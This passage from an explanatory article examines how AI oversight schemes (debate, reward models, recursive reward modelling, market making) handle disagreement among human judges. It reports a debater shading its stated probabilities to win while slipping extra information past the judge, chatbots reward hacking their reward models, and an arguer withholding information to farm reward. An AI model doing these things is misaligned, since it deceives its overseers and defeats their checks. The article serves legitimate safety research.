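and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With K = 1, d is 150. The paper's formula does not give the base of the logarithm, but the proof allows the sample a 2% chance of missing the true share by too much, and its inequality puts that chance at 2e<sup>−r/(192d²)</sup>. A natural logarithm makes this exactly 2%, while a base-10 logarithm would leave it at 27%. With the natural logarithm, r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million human answers to a single question. With K = 10 it would be about 2 billion.

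An ordinary opinion poll needs far fewer. To estimate a share within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384 answers.

Most of the difference comes from precision. The verifier rejects A's figure if it differs from the sample by 1/(4d), or 0.17 percentage points when K = 1, and the proof requires the sample to be accurate to half of that. The sample must therefore be 60 times as precise as the poll. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the precision, so the sample needs 3,600 times as many answers as the poll, or about 1.4 million. A stricter confidence level and a loose inequality account for the rest of the difference.

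The figure of 20 million answers overstates what the method needs, because the constants in such proofs are chosen for convenience. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tighter bound, gives the same guarantee with 3.3 million. If d is also lowered from 150K to 10K, the proof still works with about 15,000 answers for K = 1, but the guarantee is weaker. True claims might then win only 54% of debates and false ones as many as 49%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean version has different constants, which they advise readers to trust when in doubt.

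The protocol's theoretical advantage is that r does not grow with the length of the plan, but the constants still determine when it is worth using. A developer could instead carry out the whole plan once, with a person answering every question, and get the right result at least two-thirds of the time. With the published constants, a challenged debate needs fewer human answers than that only if the plan contains more than about 20 million human judgements.

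An honest debater also has to predict the share of "yes" answers people would give to within about a tenth of a percentage point on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and ask whether the protocol could work with less accurate predictions.

A looser tolerance would require less work but leave debaters more room to slant their reports. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can shade its stated probabilities slightly in a chosen direction and still win. With a tolerance of five points, for example, a debater could report every 60% share as 64%. Over many rounds, these shifts can convey a lot of information about a matter the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for deviations that persist across rounds, which makes more work for the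 verifier.

### Disagreements outside the guarantee

The protocol treats every human answer as an independent draw. Holland and colleagues spell out that this applies even when someone asks the same question again. A 60% share of "yes" answers could mean that 60% of doctors always say "yes", or that every doctor says "yes" 60% of the time. The model does not distinguish between the two, so it leaves out lasting differences between people.

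This can change the result when a plan includes several related questions. Suppose the ibuprofen advice passes only if doctors accept both the suggested dose and the lack of any mention of a pharmacist. The relaxed 60% of doctors accept both, and the cautious 40% accept neither. If one randomly chosen doctor answered both questions, the advice would pass 60% of the time. The protocol draws the two answers separately, so the advice passes only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In 48% of runs, the protocol combines a "yes" with a "no", a pair of answers that no doctor would give. With ten such questions, the chance of approval would fall to 0.6%.

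Debater B could not expose this with a challenge, because 60% is the correct share for each question. The developer could avoid the problem by asking doctors to accept or reject the advice as a whole, but that would lose much of the benefit of dividing a hard judgement into easier ones.

Another gap is that the guarantee covers only plans that end in "yes" more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. It doesn't cover plans whose outcomes are closer to an even split, such as asking one doctor whether to send the man to a pharmacist when 60% of doctors would say "yes".

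The developer can move such a plan out of the gap by having it ask 101 doctors and return the majority's answer, which would be "yes" about 98% of the time. This brings back majority rule and its effect on the other 40%. It also makes the outcome more sensitive to small changes in opinion. K can rise to about 8, which would multiply the answers needed for a challenge by about 64.

The model covers random variation in answers, but not questions that most people get wrong. If 70% of doctors don't know about a drug interaction and so call dangerous tablets safe, an accurate debater must report 70%, and the verifier will confirm it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when humans answer some of the questions incorrectly.

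### Arguments that survive small errors

Challenging a single step works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for arguments where neither debater can find it. In its example, a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but finding a factor may take far too long, so the opponent knows that at least one of the claims is false without knowing which.

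In prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low and breaks that claim down further. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's next probabilities conflict with the earlier ones in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, a human answer replaces the estimate. If the prover makes the false claim about the prime, the estimator can spread a little doubt over every range, and the prover cannot find a range where that doubt is badly misplaced.

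The weakness is that an estimator can also spread doubt over a correct argument. An honest prover is sure to do well only if its argument is stable. Suppose that each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being reported wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε,

for every ε and however the errors coincide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning a sixth of all the studies would erase the majority, and that is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ = 4.

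The same calculation applies to a panel's vote. ρ is the number of votes for the winning answer divided by the number of those votes that would have to switch to change the result. For five doctors, ρ is 5/3 after a unanimous vote, 2 after 4–1 and 3 after 3–2. For a panel of 101 that splits 51–50, it is 51.

Close votes therefore make the protocol harder to train with. For an argument three levels deep, an honest prover can count on an average reward of only 1/ρ⁴, which is about 1/8 if ρ is 5/3 at every level and 1/81 if ρ is 3. An honest prover that has only unstable arguments may lose even though its conclusion is true. In medical advice, the protocol would reject some sound answers that rest on narrow majorities. False conclusions gain no advantage, because the protocol's protection against a dishonest prover does not depend on stability.

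The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities and had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version instead limits each claim's overall chance of error and lets errors coincide in any way. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* shows why coinciding errors matter in an earlier construction, which took a majority vote among independent pieces of evidence to make arguments stable.

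Suppose five pieces of evidence agree, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If all five rely on the same flawed source, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. Checking the pieces one at a time would reveal nothing unusual, because each is still wrong 5% of the time. The current definition allows for this by limiting the majority's error rate, which with ρ = 5/3 is at most 8.3% however the errors coincide.

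The prover-estimator theory also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is a fixed "yes" or "no". A split panel would have to settle on one answer before the protocol could use it, so the theory doesn't cover how to treat the split.

### How much of a debate a panel must read

A panel is more practical for a developer if its members don't all have to read everything. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the necessary reading with debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) that a judge must read from a debate and its input to decide correctly.

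Their method has one debater write out every step of a calculation and the other point to one step that it considers wrong. The judge reads which step that is, then checks its result against the two values it depends on. For a calculation of *m* steps, the judge reads at most

log<sub>2</sub> m + 3 bits.

In a calculation with a million steps, about 20 bits identify the disputed step, and three more bits are enough to check it. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

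Even if five judges each read all 23 bits, they would read 115 in total, a tiny fraction of the calculation. In the ibuprofen debate, five doctors could each look up whether a reference book lists a particular interaction, and they would seldom split on such a narrow check. In *MKA*, all three human raters agreed on almost every factual criterion. Under the theory, using a panel therefore seems to require the least extra work on the steps where judges are least likely to disagree.

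It also relies on the favourable assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one always finds the faulty step, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save very little work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how much effort questions about human values require as an open problem.

A debate about the ibuprofen advice might end with the question of whether a chatbot may leave out the pharmacist. Each doctor could read that question quickly, but one doctor's answer would not show how the others would vote. It would still take about 384 doctors to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share who would accept the omission.

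## Split verdicts in reward models and recursive reward modelling

In a debate, a judge rules on one dispute at a time. A reward model learns from many human verdicts and then scores answers that nobody has read, so how it handles split verdicts can affect everything the chatbot learns to say.

### What a 60–40 split becomes

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn these choices into scores. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

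P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the judges' choices. If 60% of the choices favour A, the best-fitting gap is

r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Suppose answer A is that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for the man with the headache, and answer B is that he should ask a pharmacist first. A gap of 0.41 could mean that every doctor finds the choice hard and picks A six times out of ten. It could also mean that 60% of doctors always pick A and 40% always pick B. Both cases produce the same totals, and the reward model usually has no record of who made each choice, so it learns the same gap.

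Majority labels widen the gap. If a new panel of five doctors judges each of many similar pairs, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 68% of the labels and the gap grows from 0.41 to 0.77. With panels of 101, A wins about 98% and the gap is 3.9. Training on the vote share, or on every doctor's choice separately, keeps the gap at 0.41.

The chatbot's answers can fail to reflect the judges' split even if the reward model does reflect it. Developers train the chatbot to earn a high reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible chatbot multiplies its original odds of giving A over B by e<sup>gap/β</sup>, where the gap is A's reward minus B's. If it was equally likely to give either answer before training, then with a gap of 0.41 it gives A 60% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 0.1.

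Real reward models seem to lose some of the disagreement between raters before that stage. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly over matters such as length, format or an unclear request. A reward model trained on the second dataset's combined ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed which was better. The gap was 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred each answer, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. The model treated strong disagreement more like agreement than like a tie. One likely reason is that a model that has learned to favour longer answers will do so even where raters disagree about length.

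### How pooled comparisons can overturn a majority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. It proves that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of judges who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all other answers.

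Now add answer C, which refuses to discuss medicines and sends the man to a doctor. Suppose 60% of doctors rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Doctors who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is preferred to B by 60% of doctors and to C by 60%, but B has the highest average win rate because every doctor prefers it to C. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that 58% of doctors prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

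The result may be welcome here, since no doctor ranks B last. But if the developer leaves C out, A wins by 60 to 40, so whoever chooses the answers for comparison can change the winner. Judges can change it too. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences.

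Comparisons also don't record how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, that information may decide whether they can afford college. A chatbot trained on the pooled comparisons learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone, however many there are.

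Averaging numerical ratings would solve that problem, but it would give more influence to people who hold extreme views or exaggerate. Pooled comparisons also work well if the hidden influences act like random noise of the same kind on every answer, because they then rank answers by average benefit. They therefore cope better with scattered mistakes than with lasting differences between judges.

### Predicting how much judges disagree

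Some reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The usual version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely the scores spread. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(s<sub>A</sub>² + s<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A 60–40 split requires the fraction to be about 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10.

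Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of either. They solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for individual answers, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar.

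Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but judges disagree far more about the second.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes, ranging from about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They then tested them on RewardBench, which checks how often a model picks the better of two answers. The table gives the accuracy of a model with three billion parameters after training on two of the datasets:

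| Training target | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Vote share | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and variance with two bars (three versions) | 78.4–82.1% | 79.9–83.8% |

Predicting a variance helped little without the bars. When the researchers used MultiPref reward models to train a chatbot, majority labels and the plain mean-and-variance model soon led to reward hacking, in which the chatbot raises its score without giving better answers. Training with the two-bar models stayed stable. Another reward model measured the quality of the chatbot's answers, so this comparison does not show what people would have thought of them.

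Extra supervision, rather than modelling disagreement, could explain much of the method's advantage, because the labels for the bars came from other reward models and AI judges, and the competing methods did not receive them. The predicted variance may also reflect how those AI systems score answers as much as how people disagree. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, vote-share training on MultiPref scored 59.3%, higher than the 58.2% for one of the two-bar versions.

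A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't show that judges have split into two opposed groups. If 60% of doctors give an answer 10 out of 10 and 40% give it 2, the mean is 6.8, which no doctor gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts the probability of every rating on a scale, which allows several peaks. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but these are gains in picking the preferred answer and do not show that the model's peaks match real groups of people.

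### What each method rewards on a contested question

The methods can recommend different answers even when the doctors' views are the same. Suppose the 60% of doctors who prefer A score answers A, B and C at 10, 5 and 4, and the cautious 40% score them at 2, 6 and 5. A reward model that learned these views accurately would give its highest reward to the following answers:

| Training target | If A, B and C are available | If only A and C are available |
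|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | A |
| Vote share | B | A |
| Average score | A | A |
| Average score minus one standard deviation | B | C |
| Score from the least satisfied group | B | C |

Trained on majority labels, the chatbot learns to reassure the man as if every doctor agreed. Trained on vote shares, it learns the Borda winner, which is the compromise if C is among the options and the reassuring answer otherwise. Averaging the scores favours A because its supporters score it so highly.

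Subtracting the standard deviation penalises contested answers. A's reward falls from 6.8 to 2.9, while B's falls only from 5.4 to 4.9. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a stricter penalty on a dataset where raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which criterion applied to each pair. On prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Using a score from the bottom 1% of each predicted distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty would protect a group of people.

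Using the score from the least satisfied group protects a minority more directly, because the chatbot cannot offset a terrible answer for one group by pleasing another. MaxMin-RLHF, one method that aims to do this, needs a way to tell the groups apart. Somebody must then decide which groups count, as in jury learning. A small group with extreme standards could also determine the answer for everyone.

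Both protective methods have a drawback when no good compromise exists. If only A and C are available, the methods make the chatbot refuse to discuss medicines, although neither group scores that answer above 5. After training on many contested subjects, such a chatbot could become evasive about all of them. A developer who wants to protect minorities therefore also needs a way to find answers like B.

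Another option is to drop contested answers from training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines the confidence of a panel of AI judges and discards outputs they disagree on. The resulting chatbot did better on tests of medicine and science than chatbots trained with any one of the judges. But like abstention, this method leaves the chatbot without guidance on contested questions.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants rated chatbot answers to prompts about gender, and the researchers trained seven models on the results. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than using majority labels did. But each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all also provided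 about three times as many training examples, which could account for part of the gain. Lower toxicity also does not show that the models represented the raters' different views.

### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing judges to choose between two answers can create a split that wouldn't arise if they were asked which answers they accept. If doctors accept any answer they score at 5 or more, 60% accept A, all of them accept B and 40% accept C. A still beats B by 60 to 40 in a direct comparison, which doesn't show that every doctor accepts B.

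*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that pooling verdicts into a single winner discards acceptable alternatives. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, formed in 1963. Reasonable people could accept either date, but a reward model that rewards only one answer teaches the chatbot to give only that one.

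In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three judges. In 41% of cases, two or more answers tied for the most support.

The 79% figure mainly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The figure therefore does not show that the alternatives came from distinct cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples. They also did not train a reward model, and an ordinary one would score a slightly less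 popular answer slightly lower instead of deleting it.

Their practical point holds even if people accepted answers for mundane reasons. If nearly everyone accepts two answers, a developer has little reason to train the chatbot to avoid one of them. Rewarding both equally would let the chatbot give whichever suits the user, or give both dates for Malaysia's independence. Chua and colleagues note that methods for representing diverse preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF, can still select a single answer per prompt.

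### How a split passes to the next level

Recursive reward modelling uses an assistant trained at one level to help people judge at the next. Leike and colleagues expect people to rely on assistants for more of the evaluation as the levels rise. A disputed verdict at an early level can therefore influence many later ones.

Suppose five doctors judge how an assistant should describe a drug interaction, and three call it minor while two call it serious. If the assistant is trained on the majority label, it learns to call the interaction minor. At the next level, another five doctors use the assistant's notes to judge advice about ibuprofen. All five read that the interaction is minor, but they don't learn that two of the first five doctors called it serious.

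Suppose each doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, at both levels. If the assistant perfectly learns the majority view of five independent doctors, it is right 83.7% of the time. Suppose also that each doctor at the next level follows the assistant on half the questions and their own judgement on the rest.

| Five doctors at the second level | One doctor is right | Majority is right | All five agree | Unanimous verdict is right |
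|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.0% | 83.7% | 17% | 98.6% |
| One shared assistant | 76.8% | 85.3% | 39% | 95.1% |
| Equally accurate doctors with independent errors | 76.8% | 91.5% | 27% | 99.8% |

The assistant makes each doctor more accurate but hardly improves the majority verdict, because the doctors now tend to be wrong on the same cases. Their errors have a correlation of 0.19, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.8 independent doctors. Unanimous verdicts become more than twice as common and more than three times as likely to be wrong. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would greatly overestimate how much oversight had improved.

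A shared assistant can hide disagreement on questions of value. Suppose 40% of doctors want the man to see a pharmacist, but the assistant was trained on the majority label and never raises the subject. If half of the cautious doctors at the next level don't think of it unprompted, only 20% of verdicts will favour the pharmacist. A reward model trained on those vote shares will learn a gap of 1.39 instead of 0.41, although no doctor has changed their mind. A majority label can thus cause an evaluation to neglect some aspect of a task, and Leike and colleagues warn that the next system may optimise a neglected aspect in an undesirable direction.

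They suggest that groups of AI systems might keep small mistakes from growing. In this example, giving each doctor a separate assistant, trained on a different doctor's verdicts, would make the errors independent again. But each assistant would be right only 70% of the time, so the panel would do no better than without assistants. It may be more useful for a shared assistant to report the original vote. Doctors who read that three of five colleagues called an interaction minor have a reason to look it up, and cautious doctors are reminded that they can ask the pharmacist. Recording each doctor's verdict before they see the assistant's notes would also show how much of the later agreement comes from the assistant.

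### Experiments on recursive judging

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large experiment in which AI models summarised whole novels. The researchers divided each book into about 200 passages on average. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People compared summaries at different levels, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons.

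Above the lowest level, people judged each summary only against the model-written text it was based on, not against the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, but the model's summary described a marriage proposal. Any number of judges who read only that summary could all accept the same mistake. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. They thought letting judges consult the original text might help.

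For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the models' summaries. They agreed on which summary was better nearly 80% of the time. But they had read the whole books, so the figure does not show how often judges who depend on a model's notes agree, or whether their agreement can be trusted.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging becomes easier at higher levels. They recruited 32 graduates for five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the lowest level, a person answered a question. At the next, someone read two such answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. Someone else then read two critiques and chose again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

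| Task | One person answers | Majority of five answers | After reading two answers | After also reading two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Civil service examination | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

The majority of five answers is the fairest comparison for the last column, since both use five people's work. The last column is higher on every task, by 1.6 to 8.8 points, though with 64 questions, 1.6 points is a single question. The final judges also did better than a simple count of the earlier choices would have, so they must have added some judgement of their own.

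The gains were less consistent when people judged work by AI models. Wen and colleagues used two models on harder mathematics and English questions. People were always more accurate when they judged the models' answers or critiques than when they worked alone. With the smaller model's work on the English test, for instance, they were right 34.4% of the time alone, 59.4% after reading its answers and 67.2% after reading its critiques. But adding another level of critique lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

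The part of the study that used only AI judges shows how disagreement passed between levels. When Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that is now old, received one right answer and one wrong one, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time. It was correct 98.4% of the time when both answers were right and 1.1% when both were wrong. At the next level of critique, the corresponding figures were 55.7%, 97.1% and 1.6%. Because shared mistakes almost always survived, reducing a split to a majority label before passing it up would remove the next judge's chance to choose correctly whenever the majority was wrong.

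Later research has looked at longer chains of oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system.

None of these experiments tests rules for passing split verdicts from one level to the next. Wen and colleagues passed pairs of answers and critiques upwards, but did not compare this with passing up a majority label or a vote share. Their main results cover accuracy, confidence and time, not how often people who judged the same material agreed. A direct test could train two assistants on the same doctors' verdicts, one to report the majority label and the other to report the vote. Two separate panels would then judge the same advice, each with a different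 assistant. If the panel that saw the votes agreed less often but was right more often when it did agree, that would be good evidence for passing the split upwards.

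## Split verdicts in market-based oversight

Market making trains a model to forecast what a judge will believe, so a developer with a panel of judges must first decide whose belief the model should forecast.

### Why the forecast should settle

In *AI safety via market making*, a predictor model is rewarded for forecasting the judge's final belief, and an arguer model is rewarded for shifting that forecast. The models stop when the forecast settles or after a set number of rounds.

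The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens, so the price works as a probability. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays if a certain doctor ends up calling the ibuprofen advice safe. A trader who knows an argument that would raise the chance of that verdict to 75% can buy the contract, make the argument and expect to gain 15 cents. A trader whose argument would lower the chance to 45% can buy the opposite contract for 40 cents and expect the same gain. If traders are free to do this and the price stays at 60 cents, they probably know of no argument that would change it. Hubinger hopes that a trained predictor will likewise allow for arguments that nobody has made yet.

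Both models must consider only the current round. An arguer that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each one.

Commenters on the post doubted that the prediction would settle even then. In one example, a judge estimates how many of a large number of coins landed heads, but sees only the coins that the arguer reveals and assumes that half of the rest are heads. Each revealed coin moves the estimate by half a head. If the predictor gave the true total from the start, the arguer would earn nothing, so it would do better to reveal coins at random and keep the predictor uncertain. Hubinger answered that an arguer that considers only the direct effect of its next argument would not do this, but conceded that it was unclear how to ensure that training would produce such an arguer.

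A settled prediction also shows only that no further argument would change the judge's mind, not that the judge is right. The proposal assumes one human judge throughout.

### What the contract pays on

With a panel, a contract could pay on the verdict of one random judge, on the vote share or on the majority. The table gives its fair price in dollars for different levels of support among doctors who have heard every relevant argument:

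| The contract pays | 40% would say "safe" | 60% would say "safe" | 75% would say "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if one random doctor says "safe" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The vote share of five random doctors | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| $1 if most of five random doctors say "safe" | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| $1 if most of 101 random doctors say "safe" | 0.02 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The first two contracts have the same price, but the vote share gives a steadier training signal. At 60% support, the standard deviation of the payment is 49 cents with one doctor and 22 cents with the vote share of five. Asking one doctor per question is cheaper, and over enough questions the predictor should learn the same forecast with either contract.

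A contract on the majority doesn't show how large the minority is. A reader could easily take a forecast of 98% to mean that doctors hardly disagree, when 40% of them reject the advice. The exchange might also stop before anyone answers the minority's objections, because with 101 doctors and 60% support, an argument that would win over half of the minority could raise the price by only two cents. Under a vote-share contract, the same argument would raise it by 20 cents.

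Hubinger's judge states a probability instead of voting, so a contract could also pay on the panel's average probability. But an average of 60% could come from five doctors who are each 60% sure that the advice is safe, or from three who are certain it is safe and two who are certain it isn't. A vote-share contract would pay $1 in the first case and 60 cents in the second.

### Doubt and disagreement at the same price

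Suppose everyone knows which tablets the man with the headache takes, and 60% of doctors would accept the advice. A vote-share contract is then worth 60 cents. Now suppose nobody knows which tablets he takes, but the doctors will find out before they vote. There is a 60% chance that the tablets are harmless with ibuprofen, in which case every doctor will accept the advice, and a 40% chance that they are dangerous, in which case none will. The contract is again worth 60 cents, although the doctors will all vote the same way.

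A second contract could tell these cases apart by paying $1 if two randomly chosen doctors both say "safe". It would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 cents in the first case and 60 cents in the second. In general, if S is the vote share in a large pool of doctors and p is its expected value, then

p(1 − p) = E[S(1 − S)] + Var(S).

The left side is the total uncertainty about one random doctor's verdict. On the right, the first term measures how much the doctors will disagree, and the second measures traders' doubt about the vote share. The two-doctor contract is worth E[S²], so disagreement is the first contract's price minus the second's, and doubt is the second price minus the square of the first. If traders thought it equally likely that 90% or 30% of doctors would accept the advice, the contracts would cost 60 and 45 cents. Of the total uncertainty of 0.24, disagreement would then account for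 0.15 and doubt for 0.09.

Even two prices cannot show why the doctors disagree. If nobody ever tells them which tablets the man takes, some will guess that the tablets are harmless and others will not. Both prices would look the same if the doctors disagreed instead about how cautious a chatbot should be.

### Paying for information instead of forecasts

Hubinger first described market making for yes-or-no questions, then sketched a version in which the predictor gives a probability for every answer the judge might write. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea to any decision by rewarding AI systems for useful information.

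The paper begins with an old problem in economics, which is that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have seen it. An earlier design called the Information Bazaar lets a buyer's AI agent read the information and decide whether to buy it. But the agent still does not know what the seller has left out. In an example with the paper's numbers, a doctor puts the chance that some advice is unsafe at 10%. A report of harm would raise this to 40%, and learning about a flaw in the report would lower it to 20%. A seller who knows both facts might be rewarded for how much the doctor's forecast seems to have improved, measured by the change in the logarithm of the probability. The seller would earn ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for the report alone but only ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for the report and its flaw, and so leaves out the flaw.

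Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's Recursive Inspection Protocol lets the agent ask the market whether an offer is worth buying, then whether that advice is worth buying, and so on to a fixed depth. The agent keeps all the information it buys, because forgetting part of it could lead to a worse choice. For example, someone who learns that raw legumes are toxic but forgets that boiling removes the toxin might settle for a less healthy meal of rice. The two researchers prove that an agent that does not yet know what the market will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that bases decisions only on purchased information.

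The protocol suits information that sellers already have. For training AI systems, the paper proposes a separate marginal value mechanism, which generalises market making. Copies of a model take turns adding information, and a human evaluator records their current choice after each addition. The process stops when the next copy predicts no gain from adding anything. The evaluator then uses everything the copies have revealed to estimate how much each addition improved the choice. Each copy's reward is that estimate minus the cost of its information, so a copy that adds something misleading loses the reward for it if a later copy exposes it.

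The mechanism can still suppress the truth. If a correct note invites a cheap but misleading rebuttal, and answering the rebuttal costs more than the answer would earn, the first copy will not offer the note. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this and hope to find a limit on how bad the outcome can get.

They built a working server for the protocol but ran no experiment, so neither people nor models judged anything. Their mathematics also covers only a single evaluator with one set of preferences. A panel would need a rule for combining its members' scores even to decide whether a note had helped. In the earlier reward-model example, 60% of doctors scored the reassuring answer 10 and the one that mentions a pharmacist 5, while the other 40% scored them 2 and 6. A note that moves the panel from the pharmacist answer to the reassuring one raises the first group's score by 5 and lowers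 the second group's by 4. The average rises by 1.4, so a rule based on averages would reward the note, but a rule that protects the less satisfied group would penalise it.

### An experiment without human judges

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) tested a simplified form of market making in which two copies of the same AI model played the market maker and the trader. The market maker stated a claim, its reasoning and a prediction between 0 and 1, and the trader wrote an argument meant to move the prediction as far as possible. They repeated this until the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other or the market maker had made ten predictions. The study compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last judgements on five sets of questions about common misconceptions, general knowledge and ethics.

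| Model family | Change in accuracy, lowest and highest average for a question set |
|---|---|
| GPT (five models) | −1.0 to +2.7 points |
| Qwen (seven models) | +6.1 to +10.0 points |
| Llama (four models) | −0.9 to +5.0 points |

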